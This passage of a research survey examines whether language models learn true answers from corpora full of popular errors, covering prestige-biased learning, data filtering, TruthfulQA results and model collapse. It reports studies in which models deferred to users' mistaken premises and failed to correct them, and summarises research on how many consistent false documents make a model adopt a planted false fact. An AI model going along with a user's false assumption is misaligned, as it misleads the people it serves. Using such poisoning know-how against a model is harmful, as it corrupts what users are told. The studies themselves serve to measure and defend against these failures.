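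The surviving result is fairly narrow. It comes from formal mathematics, the largest models saw less than half of their corpus, and most conditions had only two training runs. The type of model may matter too. A GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters gave the correct answer 51% of the time against random errors, compared with 57% for a slightly larger model of a newer design.

Krestnikov tried to extend the experiment to Wikipedia by replacing names. When every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", the true paragraph was more probable in only 46% to 49% of pairs, so consistent errors also kept the model from favoring the truth in ordinary text. The effect of random replacements could not be measured because there were too many possible errors. Even paragraphs with one name to replace had almost 2,800, which together received most of the probability even in a model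 trained only on the original text.

### How far this applies to production models

These experiments suggest that a model can be more accurate than its sources when it can't predict how they will go wrong, or when people who know the answer write more about the question. Nobody has repeated Krestnikov's comparison of scattered and consistent errors at the scale of a production model, so we don't know how much the difference matters there. Production models also learn about a subject from many kinds of text, so whether they learn a false claim also depends on everything else in the corpus that bears on it.

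Some evidence comes from models that had already learned the correct answer. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France, each paired with one plausible false alternative. The models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when 10% of the new text was false, 27% to 33% when half was, and more than 55% when at least 90% was. Typically another 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version. Excluding those, very roughly 35% to 50% of answers were false in the even mix, so earlier training gave only limited protection against the false text. The largest model was no more resistant, giving false answers up to about 64% of the time.

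The amount of false text matters as well as its share. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model's measured rate of belief in 40 false facts rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, but reached only 32% with 500. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that models typically began to adopt a false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents that consistently supported it, and that less plausible facts needed more. The two papers use different tests and facts, so their results don't give a general threshold. The results do indicate that consistent false text can overcome earlier training, and that prior knowledge makes this harder.

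The idea of a vote also applies to how developers improve reasoning. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) describes growing evidence that reinforcement learning on checkable problems mainly concentrates probability on reasoning that the base model already produces. Karan and Du got comparable and sometimes better results without rewards or further training, by favouring a base model's more probable solutions. But when Talwar and colleagues trained models to match this sharpened distribution closely, the gains were noisy and appeared only for certain models and tasks. They conclude that the benefit comes from finding solutions to which the base model already assigns high probability, not from matching the distribution exactly.

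This is encouraging for mathematics and programming, where a solution can go wrong in many ways and wrong attempts often reach different answers, but less so for questions with one popular wrong answer.

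## Does giving more weight to reputable sources help?

A vote that counts all writers equally can't correct a mistake most of them share, but it may be corrected if the people who know the answer get enough extra weight. If biologists write that bats can see and most other people write that they are blind, a learner who listens mainly to biologists gets the right answer from a small minority. But the learner first has to work out which sources deserve more weight without already knowing the answer.

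### Why deference can point to skill

Henrich and Gil-White (2001) argue in *The evolution of prestige* that natural selection favoured learners who could pick out the most successful people and copy them. Learners also needed to spend time near these people, so they flattered and deferred to them. Newcomers could then decide whom to copy by seeing who received the most deference. Henrich and Gil-White distinguish prestige, which people grant freely, from dominance, which depends on force or the threat of it.

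Deference is useful because skill is often hard to see. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, give the example of hunting large, scattered game, where luck strongly affects what a hunter brings home. Suppose a good hunter succeeds on 40% of days and a mediocre one on 25%. A newcomer who watches both for one day and follows the more successful one, tossing a coin if they tie, picks the better hunter only 57.5% of the time. But if 101 villagers each choose this way after watching on different days, most of them follow the better hunter about 94% of the time. *Acculturation and market integration are associated with greater trust* cites this averaging over many performances as a reason to rely on prestige.

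The calculation applies the jury theorem again, with villagers voting on hunters instead of answers. It relies on the same assumptions, including that the villagers judge independently.

### When prestige and skill come apart

Field studies give mixed evidence that prestigious people are more skilled. Jiménez and Mesoudi report that among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, a man's reputation as a hunter predicted his aim, his strength with a bow and his knowledge of animal calls, but not his eyesight. In Bolivia, researchers asked Tsimane villagers to name important men and explain their choices. The villagers cited formal positions for 72% of the nominations and knowledge for 2.5%, and prestige had no significant link with knowledge of medicinal plants. Jiménez and Mesoudi criticise that study for counting the most common answer about each plant as correct, because it might be wrong.

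People can also earn prestige in one field and influence another. Kunst and Mesoudi note that it is easier to copy the footballer Kylian Mbappé in general than to work out which parts of his training made him successful, but someone who copies him in general may copy his hairstyle too. *Trusting the experts* (Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan, 2021) addresses this problem. A later review, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, reports that participants preferred to learn from people who had gained prestige in the relevant field, and that participants relied on prestige only when it was a good guide to success and they couldn't see success directly.

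People were less careful in an older experiment, in which they designed virtual arrowheads and could see how long others had spent looking at each design. Jiménez and Mesoudi report that participants relied on viewing time about as much as on the designers' actual scores, although viewing time was not correlated with success.

Some signs of prestige, such as a confident manner or a suit, are easy to fake because they don't require any knowledge. Jiménez and Mesoudi consider other people's attention harder to fake, although people can buy links and followers on the web. Even genuine attention is weak evidence of skill if people give it mainly because others have.

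Egozi and Ram (2024), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, modelled this last problem. In their model, newcomers take turns choosing someone to copy. The chance of choosing a particular person is proportional to

α × (that person's success) + (1 − α) × (number of newcomers who have already chosen that person)

where α is the weight on success. If α is the same for everyone, the average number of copiers a person gets depends only on success. But with a low α, a few lucky early choices attract many later ones, so the actual numbers become very uneven. As Egozi and Ram show, a population of N people then changes as erratically as one with only αN + (1 − α) people who choose by success alone.

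The table applies their formula to a population of 1,000 people, 10% of whom start out using a better method. The old method's success score is 4.4% lower than the better method's.

| Weight on success (α) | Equivalent population | Chance that the better method takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| 10% | about 101 | 59% |
| 1% | about 11 | 15% |

A method with no advantage would take over 10% of the time, so with a weight of 1% on success, being better hardly helps.

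Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026) measured how much people rely on prestige in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*. They recruited 800 people in groups of ten. Participants judged whether a display contained more blue or yellow dots, then had to choose a group member to copy. They saw how many times the group had copied each member, and how many of that member's last 1, 3, 5 or 10 judgments were correct. A member whom others had copied twice as often as another received nearly seven times as much of the influence that came from prestige.

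Participants who saw only one past judgment gave prestige 3.35 times as much weight as accuracy, while for those who saw ten, the ratio was 0.4. People relied on prestige most when they knew least about accuracy, which was also when prestige was least informative, because the group had little information for identifying its best members. Some poor performers gained large followings, and the link between prestige and skill was too weak to establish. Even so, prestige may have been a better guide than a single past judgment.

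### How developers choose and weight sources

Developers face the newcomer's problem on a much larger scale. They can't check the claims on billions of web pages, so they use signals of quality that are easier to measure.

In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. Radford, Wu and colleagues took that score as a sign that other users had found the link interesting, educational or just funny (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). The threshold therefore measures the taste of a few readers on one website, and a page with an entertaining myth about bats could easily pass it.

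Developers can also repeat sources they trust. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3's training covered its Wikipedia text about 3.4 times, but its filtered web crawl only about 0.44 times. A Wikipedia passage therefore had about 7.7 times the weight of a passage from the crawl. By the formula for over-representation, an answer that appeared only in Wikipedia would outweigh a rival that appeared only in the crawl if more than 11.5% of the passages giving either answer came from Wikipedia. OpenAI favoured one collection of books in this way, which training covered 1.9 times, but not a larger one, which it covered only 0.43 times. These weights reflect the developers' judgment of whole collections, so good and bad articles in the same collection get the same weight.

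Quality classifiers score individual pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish unfiltered web pages from Wikipedia, books and pages linked on Reddit. It then randomly sampled pages from the crawl, favoring those with higher scores. The score measures how closely a page's words resemble those of the reference texts, so a fluent article that says bats are blind can score higher than a bat researcher's hurried forum post.

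Later classifiers use different reference texts. *DataComp-LM* (2024) used example answers written to train AI assistants and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and kept roughly the top tenth of pages. For FineWeb-Edu (2024), Llama 3 rated about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a smaller model learned to imitate the ratings. Keeping pages that scored at least 3 reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. In Olmo 3's training, the highest-scoring web pages appear several times.

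This kind of filtering can help. In a comparison by FineWeb-Edu's developers, it raised a model's score on a broad test of academic knowledge from 33% to 37%, and on a test of school science from 46% to 57%. Both tests' questions resemble the material the classifier selects. The gains don't show that the filter removes popular misconceptions, which can also appear in pages written for schools.

Filters also favour some groups' writing. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 classifier and applied it to articles from US high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. The scores did not track the factual reliability of news sources or the literary acclaim of books. In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues tested ten filters on 10.3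 million web pages where people or organisations describe themselves. Some quality filters in effect selected pages by topic, and some language filters missed English text from certain parts of the world.

These preferences can make a corpus less accurate when the people who know an answer write in a style that scores poorly. Suppose that 60 passages, mostly informal ones by residents, describe a local custom correctly, and 40, mostly from travel sites, describe it incorrectly. If a filter keeps a quarter of the correct passages and half of the incorrect ones, 15 correct and 20 incorrect passages remain, so the wrong description becomes more common than the right one.

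### Do models learn whom to trust?

Models can learn to prefer some sources over others without any weighting by developers, as Llama 2 did when Li and colleagues trained it on conflicting biographies. It preferred newspaper style to social media posts in 61% of comparisons. It also preferred newspaper style to novels, even when the test sentences were written like a novel, so it was not just matching styles. Three other models preferred newspapers to social media in 57% to 77% of comparisons, and in the Pythia family this preference grew with model size.

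Li and colleagues suspected that models give more weight to a style if texts in that style usually agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they attributed passages to invented newspapers, which the model could not have seen before. For some of the people in the biographies, they added unattributed passages and varied how often these supported each group of newspapers. For the remaining people, the only evidence was one passage from each group. When the two groups had equal support elsewhere, the model favoured each about half the time. When one group had more support, the model also favoured it on the people for whom there was no other evidence.

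Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a similar effect when the model had even less information about which sources were reliable. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings and trained the model on questions and answers about each string. They also gave it passages stating whom each string stood for. Each passage began with one of two meaningless tags, and only passages with one of the tags were consistent with the answers. They then trained the model only on new tagged passages, without any questions. When tested, it had learned more from the new passages with the reliable tag.

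The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters. It disappeared when the famous name came before the string that replaced it. In one test, the model learned more from passages with an entirely new tag than from those with the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) also found that models learned to favour the more reliable of two sources describing fictional chatbots. They showed this only for recalling the descriptions, not for acting on them.

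In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that models go further and group authors by how truthful they are. Truthful authors may share enough features for a model to represent them as a type, which the paper calls a persona. The model would then infer from a prompt what type of author is writing and continue in the same way. Joshi and colleagues found that they could use a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer would be truthful before it answered. Training a model on true answers about some topics also made it more truthful on others. Both results could arise whether the model represents truth itself or surface features that often go with it, such as a careful tone.

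More recent work partly supports this. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each page's web address before its text for most of training. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the results of ordinary training while using a third less data. Adding Wikipedia's address to a prompt reduced harmful output. But adding a made-up address that sounded like a quiz site improved answers to general knowledge questions, so the model responded to a reputable-sounding name even though the site had no track record.

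*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on conflicting facts about invented people, places and products. The prompt included both versions and named a source for each, so the experiment shows how models use sources in a prompt, not how they learn from them in training. Overall, the models favoured information from government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. All 13 also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers, both signs of prestige. An academic title made only a small difference.

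### Can a trusted source outweigh the majority?

If models learn to weight sources by how well they agree with other text, they could end up giving more weight to sources that repeat the majority's mistakes. Whether this happens depends on how a source arrives at its answers.

Take a set of yes-or-no questions on which the majority is right a share m of the time. A source that makes up its own mind is right a share a of the time, and its errors are independent of the majority's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

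am + (1 − a)(1 − m)

As long as the majority's accuracy, m, is above one half, more accurate sources agree with the majority more often. If the majority is right on 90% of questions, an encyclopedia that is 98% accurate agrees with it 88.4% of the time, and a forum writer who is 60% accurate agrees with it 58% of the time. A learner who knows only these agreement rates would be right to trust the encyclopedia more.

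That trust can carry over to a question on which the majority is wrong. Suppose the learner treats each source's rate of agreement as its accuracy and its errors as independent. An encyclopedia entry then multiplies the odds of the answer it gives by 0.884/0.116, or about 7.6, and a forum post by 0.58/0.42, or about 1.4. One encyclopedia entry therefore outweighs six forum posts that give the opposite answer, but not seven. The learner can choose the true answer when only one passage in seven gives it, even though it has only measured agreement with the majority.

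The method fails when a source copies the majority. A trivia site that always repeats the most common answer is right only 90% of the time but agrees with the majority 100% of the time. The learner would trust it more than the encyclopedia and would side with it when the majority is wrong. Egozi and Ram found the same weakness in prestige, where a source also gains trust by following others.

Li and colleagues' experiment can't show whether a trusted source would overcome a majority in training, because each test case set one passage against only one other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In a further experiment, their trusted tag sometimes introduced a false statement and their distrusted tag a true one. As long as the trusted tag was right often enough and the distrusted tag wrong often enough, the model absorbed more from the trusted tag's false statements than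 from the distrusted tag's true ones. Its answers then followed the trusted statement more than the question-and-answer pairs that contradicted it. A source with a good record elsewhere can therefore outweigh contrary text. This made the answers worse in the experiment, but the same process could protect a true answer that most other passages contradict.

Repetition can outweigh a source's reputation, at least when the sources are in the prompt. Schuster and colleagues gave models one table of facts from a government agency and two identical tables from different social media users that contradicted it. Every model switched to the social media version, and the second table shifted the probabilities by 34 percentage points on average. Showing one user's table twice had almost as much effect, at 30 points. When a single table named both users as its sources, the shift was only 6 points and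 the models kept the government's version. This suggests the models were responding mostly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed.

Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues then trained a small model to give the same answers with and without repetition. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by 78% to 79% in two comparisons. Nobody has shown that this method works for repetition in a training corpus.

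During training, a model can learn both that encyclopedias say bats can see and that casual writing often calls them blind, because predicting both kinds of text requires both answers. The answer a user gets then depends partly on which kind of writing the prompt resembles. If Joshi and colleagues are right, further training on truthful answers can help by making the model write like a careful author, even on questions that this training did not cover.

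None of these methods helps if the reputable sources are wrong too. Encyclopedias are right about bats, so giving them more weight makes the correct answer more common. But selective publication can turn a false research finding into an accepted fact, which textbooks and encyclopedias then repeat. In that case, giving these sources more weight makes the false answer more common, and a model that has learned to rely on formal writing will be more likely to give that answer.

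## Do current models repeat popular misconceptions?

When researchers asked models from 2025 directly about popular misconceptions, the models usually gave fewer false answers than people did. They did much worse when a question assumed the misconception was true. In 2021, models often gave the popular false answer even to direct questions, and larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones.

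### TruthfulQA and the case for imitation

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models on 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a mistaken belief, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Models answered by greedy decoding, and an answer counted as truthful if it contained no false statement. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully. The human score of 94% comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access.

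Lin and colleagues argued that many of the false answers were imitative, meaning they were highly probable in the training text. A larger model predicts that text better, so it should repeat popular mistakes more often. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but useless reply. Mistakes that come from poor learning should become rarer as models get larger. For example, GPT-3 answered that 1,241 times 123 is 14,812, when the correct product is 152,643.

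Lin and colleagues discarded some draft questions because the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered them correctly, so its wrong answers to the remaining questions might have come from quirks in how it handled certain wording rather than from popular misconceptions. But GPT-Neo/J models, which played no part in the selection, also became less truthful with size. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores.

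The scoring rule also makes model sizes harder to compare, because it counts "No comment" as truthful. The table separates informative true answers from uninformative ones.

| Who answered | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 14.2% | 22.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 19.3% | 12.6% | 68.1% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 19.3% | 4.3% | 76.4% |
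| GPT-3, 175 billion | 18.2% | 2.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, with the truthful prompt | 21.4% | 36.7% | 41.9% |
| One person with internet access | 87% | 7% | 6% |

The larger GPT-3 models gave about as many useful true answers as the smaller ones, or slightly more. They gave fewer evasive or irrelevant answers, and mostly gave false ones instead. The truthful prompt worked mainly by making the largest model evasive again. But differences in evasion can't fully explain the larger models' worse results, because they also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't evade.

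### Results since 2021

The trend with size soon reversed. Lin and colleagues added results for InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 with further training on human preferences, and for newer models from Anthropic and DeepMind. Among the largest models in all three families, scores on the multiple-choice version rose with size. In January 2025, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* introduced a version with one true and one false answer per question. The paper estimates that the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was close to human level, although nobody had tested people on this version.

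Newer tests compare models with larger groups of people. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) tested four models on 50 myths, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model each accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o 24%. The paper compares these rates with human results of 51% and 63%. But every statement in the test was false, so a model that tended to reject statements would score well whatever it had learned about psychology.

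In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) included 16 facts alongside 20 myths about the brain and learning. Three models wrongly accepted 26% to 27% of the myths but rejected only 6% to 17% of the facts, so they were not just rejecting everything. In most studies, educators accepted 40% to 60% of such myths.

Teachers are not experts on the brain, but they have professional reasons to care about how people learn. One study that Richter and colleagues cite found that over 90% of British and Dutch teachers believed students learn better in their preferred "learning style". Teachers who knew more facts about the brain also believed more myths about it. A writer's general knowledge of a subject is therefore a poor guide to whether they are right about its popular misconceptions.

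*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) compares how 178 people in Spain and versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini from May 2025 responded to statements about autism. It reports error rates of 36.2% for people and 44.8% for models, but its item-by-item results imply that people were wrong only about 24% of the time. People agreed with about 37% of all statements, true and false, which is much closer to their reported error rate. If the calculation counted agreement with true statements as an error, the models' figure is wrong too, so this comparison can't show who did better.

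Models differ more on political pseudo-science. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of the claim that ethnic groups have genetic interests that migration threatens. In November 2025, most models rated it between 15 and 45 out of 100, but two fast versions of Grok gave it 70 to 75. All the models correctly rated a basic statement about evolution as credible and a long-refuted one as not credible. The study covers only one pseudo-scientific claim and has no human comparison. Its newest models date from February 2026, and the other tests of myths used older ones, so today's models may do better.

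### Leaked questions and revealing answers

A high score on TruthfulQA can be misleading because the questions have been public since 2021 and some have entered training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a search for shared eight-word sequences that found overlap between the test and UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and rated answers for training models. *UltraFeedback* (2023) explains that its developers removed 48 examples that matched three other test sets but did not check the rest thoroughly, and it advises users to do so. A model trained on these questions could score well without being any more truthful on other subjects.

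A model can also use the form of the answers to identify the correct one. The original multiple-choice version often listed several wrong answers that meant the same thing. Since only one answer could be correct, a model could rule these out without knowing the subject. The 2025 version removed that clue by offering only two answers, but other clues remained.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation mattered most. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. This imbalance is hard to avoid in a test of misconceptions, because the truthful answer is often "No".

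Namjoo and colleagues also cite a language model that reached 83% after training on the answers alone. That figure is harder to interpret, because a model can recognise "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" as false without seeing the question. The six features contain no such knowledge, so they are clearer evidence of a flaw in the test.

Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs in which the form of the answers most clearly revealed which was true, leaving 476 questions on which the classifier was right only 52.2% of the time. The ranking of 14 open models stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.915 between the two versions. This suggests most of the differences between those models did not come from exploiting the form of the answers. Training on the flawed version is riskier than using it to rank models. One language model trained on it was right only 26.7% of the time on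 new questions whose false answers had the features typical of true ones, compared with 45% after training on the cleaned set.

### Three causes of a false answer

A model that says bats are blind may have learned this common falsehood from its training data. When asked about the eyesight of a species that hardly anyone has described, it may instead be guessing. If a user asks "Since bats are blind, how do they find fruit?", the model may go along with the mistake even though it would have answered a neutral question correctly.

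Repeating and rewording a question can help separate these causes. A learned falsehood should come up consistently, even when the question is neutral. Guesses at a date or a name should vary from one attempt to the next, although guesses at a yes-or-no question can't vary much. Deference should disappear when the question no longer contains the user's assumption.

Richter and colleagues turned each myth into a question that a teacher might ask. For example, they asked for teaching resources for "my visual learners" instead of asking whether learning styles exist. The models failed to point out the mistake in 51% to 66% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% for direct statements. So in at least 24% of cases, the models missed a myth that they could identify when asked directly. Asking for an answer based on scientific evidence helped only slightly, but asking the models to correct unsupported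 assumptions reduced the failure rate to between 14% and 24%.

A model can leave a user's misconception uncorrected without saying anything false, for example by suggesting useful pictures and diagrams to someone who believes in learning styles. The consequences can be more serious in medicine. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* reports that models overwhelmingly failed to challenge illogical medical requests, although they had the knowledge to do so. A test with only neutral questions would miss these failures.

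### Guessing at rare facts

A model's accuracy on ordinary factual questions depends strongly on how much relevant text it was trained on. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from about 25% on questions with around ten such documents to over 55% on those with around 10,000. Well-documented questions might also be easier in other ways, so the researchers retrained a smaller model without some of the documents. Its accuracy fell on the questions those documents had covered, which shows that the documents themselves had improved accuracy.

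*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern when comparing questions about more and less popular people and things. Larger models did better than smaller ones mainly on questions about popular subjects. Giving models relevant passages to read helped most with the less popular ones.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala explain why some of these errors are unavoidable for a model that matches the frequencies of its training text. Their argument underlies the result about birthdays that appear only once in a corpus. It uses a standard statistical method, the Good-Turing estimate. Under this estimate, the share of statements whose fact appears only once is roughly the chance that the next statement from the same source gives a fact missing from the corpus. A calibrated model must therefore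 assign about that much probability to claims missing from the corpus. With birthdays, nearly all of that probability goes to false claims, because nothing in the corpus distinguishes the real date from the other 364.

This happens even if every statement in the corpus is true. A model can avoid it by declining to answer, but then its output no longer matches the frequencies in the text. The argument does not apply to facts that appear many times or follow a rule, as in arithmetic, so it can't explain popular misconceptions, which usually concern subjects that people write about often. More text about a rare fact generally helps a model learn it, but more text about bats' eyesight helps only if enough of it is correct.

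### Do models treat common claims as true?

If models learn from frequency, they might be less likely to reject a false claim that people often make. In *On Fact and Frequency*, van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) tested this with false claims about the climate. For each of three small models, they selected claims the model had called false, then reworded them in six ways to express uncertainty, such as by adding "may" or "it is believed that". The models stopped calling the claims false in about 25% of cases.

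They then asked each model to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 100, how often people make each statement. The models were more likely to stop calling a claim false if they had rated it as common. Each additional point on the scale raised the odds of this by 7.1% for GPT-4o mini, 4.9% for DeepSeek-V2 and 2.5% for Llama 3. A ten-point increase therefore roughly doubled the odds for GPT-4o mini but multiplied them by only about 1.3 for Llama 3.

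This is weak evidence that corpus frequency affects judgments of truth, because the estimates came from the models and not from counts of real text. The wording could also have influenced both answers. "It is believed that" makes a claim sound common, and it can turn a false claim into a true statement about what people believe. In at least half of cases, the models stopped calling a claim false when it had this kind of wording.

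### What explains the improvement?

Later training has some of the best experimental support as a way to make models more truthful. Lin and colleagues report that the original versions of Anthropic's model were less truthful the larger they were. Anthropic then trained the model to behave as if it always had a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless answers, and the largest version improved. Because the prompt didn't list facts about the world, this training probably changed which answers the model gave rather than the information it had learned. InstructGPT was also more truthful than the original GPT-3.

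More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but is less controlled. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that base models score well below chat models that do equally well on general tests of knowledge and mathematics. The additional training that chat models receive can't be the only cause of improvement, because newer base models also improve with size. This training also doesn't solve every problem, since all the models that deferred to teachers' mistakes had received it.

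To test the effect of access to other text, Koopman and Zuccon gave the same models one passage from a collection of web pages for each myth. Three models improved, including Llama 4, which went from accepting 8% of the myths to none. Gemini went from 8% to 10%, a difference of one myth. When Koopman and Zuccon instead supplied passages that models had written to defend the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of the myths and GPT-4o accepted 41%, but Llama 4 accepted only 4%. With passages that argued against the myths, three of the four models accepted none. Web search should therefore help when it finds a good correction, but it can do harm when it finds a persuasive article in favour of the myth.

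There is less evidence on the effect of reasoning. When Scarso and colleagues tested the claim about ethnic groups, Grok 4.1 Fast gave an average rating of 74.8 without reasoning and 50.5 with it. The ratings with reasoning varied far more between attempts, from 25 to 70, and were still higher than those of other companies' models. This comparison covers one claim and one family of models, so it doesn't show how much reasoning helps with misconceptions in general.

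Nobody has measured how much debunking text in the training data contributed to the improvement in commercial models. Debunking text is a plausible explanation, because articles that state a misconception in order to correct it may outnumber sincere statements of the myth. Koopman and Zuccon suggest this possibility, but point out that most developers don't disclose their training data. They propose training an open model on different mixtures of text that supports myths and text that refutes them. The experiments on contradictory text make it likely that the mixture would matter.

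The evidence for better sources also fails to isolate their effect. DeepMind's Gopher, whose developers favoured scientific and other high-quality text, did better on TruthfulQA as model size increased among its largest versions, but it also differed from GPT-3 in other ways. To isolate the effect of the sources, developers would have to train otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered text and test both on misconceptions.

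Even a complete account of a model's training might not explain the answers its users see. Scarso and colleagues found that Grok 4's average rating on its public website rose from 33 to 71 within two weeks, with no announced change of version, while its rating through the interface for programmers stayed at about 25. They could not establish the cause, but one possibility is a change to the hidden instructions the website gives the model before each conversation.

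## What is lost when models are trained on text written by earlier models?

People publish much of what models write, and developers collect it with the rest of the web to train later models. *Position: The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that generated content made up roughly 30% of the internet in 2025. A model trained on such text copies earlier models that were themselves trained to copy text, and it cannot learn from their output what they left out.

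### Loss by chance

Suppose ten rolls of a fair die give two ones, three twos, one three, no fours, three fives and one six. Replace the die with one weighted to match these results, so it shows a two 30% of the time and never shows a four. Roll the new die ten times, reweight it to match, and keep repeating this. Each die is an unbiased copy of the last, so on average every face keeps its share. But a face that fails to appear gets a probability of zero, and no later roll can bring it back.

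Faces disappear quickly. In ten rolls of a fair die, any given face has a (5/6)¹⁰, or 16%, chance of not appearing, and there is only a 27% chance that all six appear. In the example, the three and the six each have a probability of 10%, so each has a 35% chance of disappearing in the next round. The chance that two rolls of the current die show different faces starts at 83% and falls on average by a tenth of its value each round, to 29% after ten rounds. Eventually every roll shows the same face.

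Answers can vanish from a corpus in the same way. Suppose 20 passages address a question and only one gives the true answer. If a model trained on these passages gives each answer at the same rate, and writes the 20 new passages that its successor learns from, there is a 36% chance that none gives the true answer. A false answer that appeared once would be just as likely to vanish.

Geneticists call this process neutral drift. Gene variants that don't affect survival still become more or less common by chance, because each generation inherits a finite sample of the previous one's genes. Rare variants usually disappear first, and migrants can bring them back. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) treats a series of models as this kind of population, with fresh text written by people about the world acting as migration. If one of the ten rolls in every round used the original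 die, a lost face could return, and the average chance that two rolls differ would settle at about 54% instead of sinking towards zero.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how long a word lasts if each corpus is a sample from the one before. Each occurrence of a word leaves one occurrence in the next corpus on average, but it leaves none with probability 1/e, or 37%. If d is the chance that all descendants of one occurrence have died out after a given number of rounds, the chance after one more round is e^(d − 1). A word that occurred λ times in the original corpus has vanished with probability d^λ, because the descendants of all λ occurrences must have died out.

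| Occurrences in the original corpus | Still present after 10 rounds | Still present after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 86% |

This calculation does not depend on the size of the corpus. A word that occurs ten times is as likely to survive in a corpus of a million words as in one of a trillion, provided that each new corpus is as large as the last.

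### The experiment that made the problem famous

Model collapse is the loss of rare content and quality when developers train models repeatedly on the output of earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, brought it to wide attention. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model starts to lose improbable content, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. They consider sampling error the main cause. Errors also arise because a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, or because training may not find the best version of the model. All these errors can build up over generations.

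Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a pretrained model with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles cut into blocks of 64 tokens and had it write a continuation of every block. They then trained another copy of the pretrained model on these continuations, and repeated the process. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about revival architecture, while the fifth-generation model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers included 10% of the original text in every round, performance declined only slightly.

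The models in this experiment wrote their continuations by beam search, which looks for a highly probable sequence instead of drawing tokens at random. Beam search favours common text even before any text is lost by chance, so the experiment does not measure drift alone.

### Why keeping the old text helps

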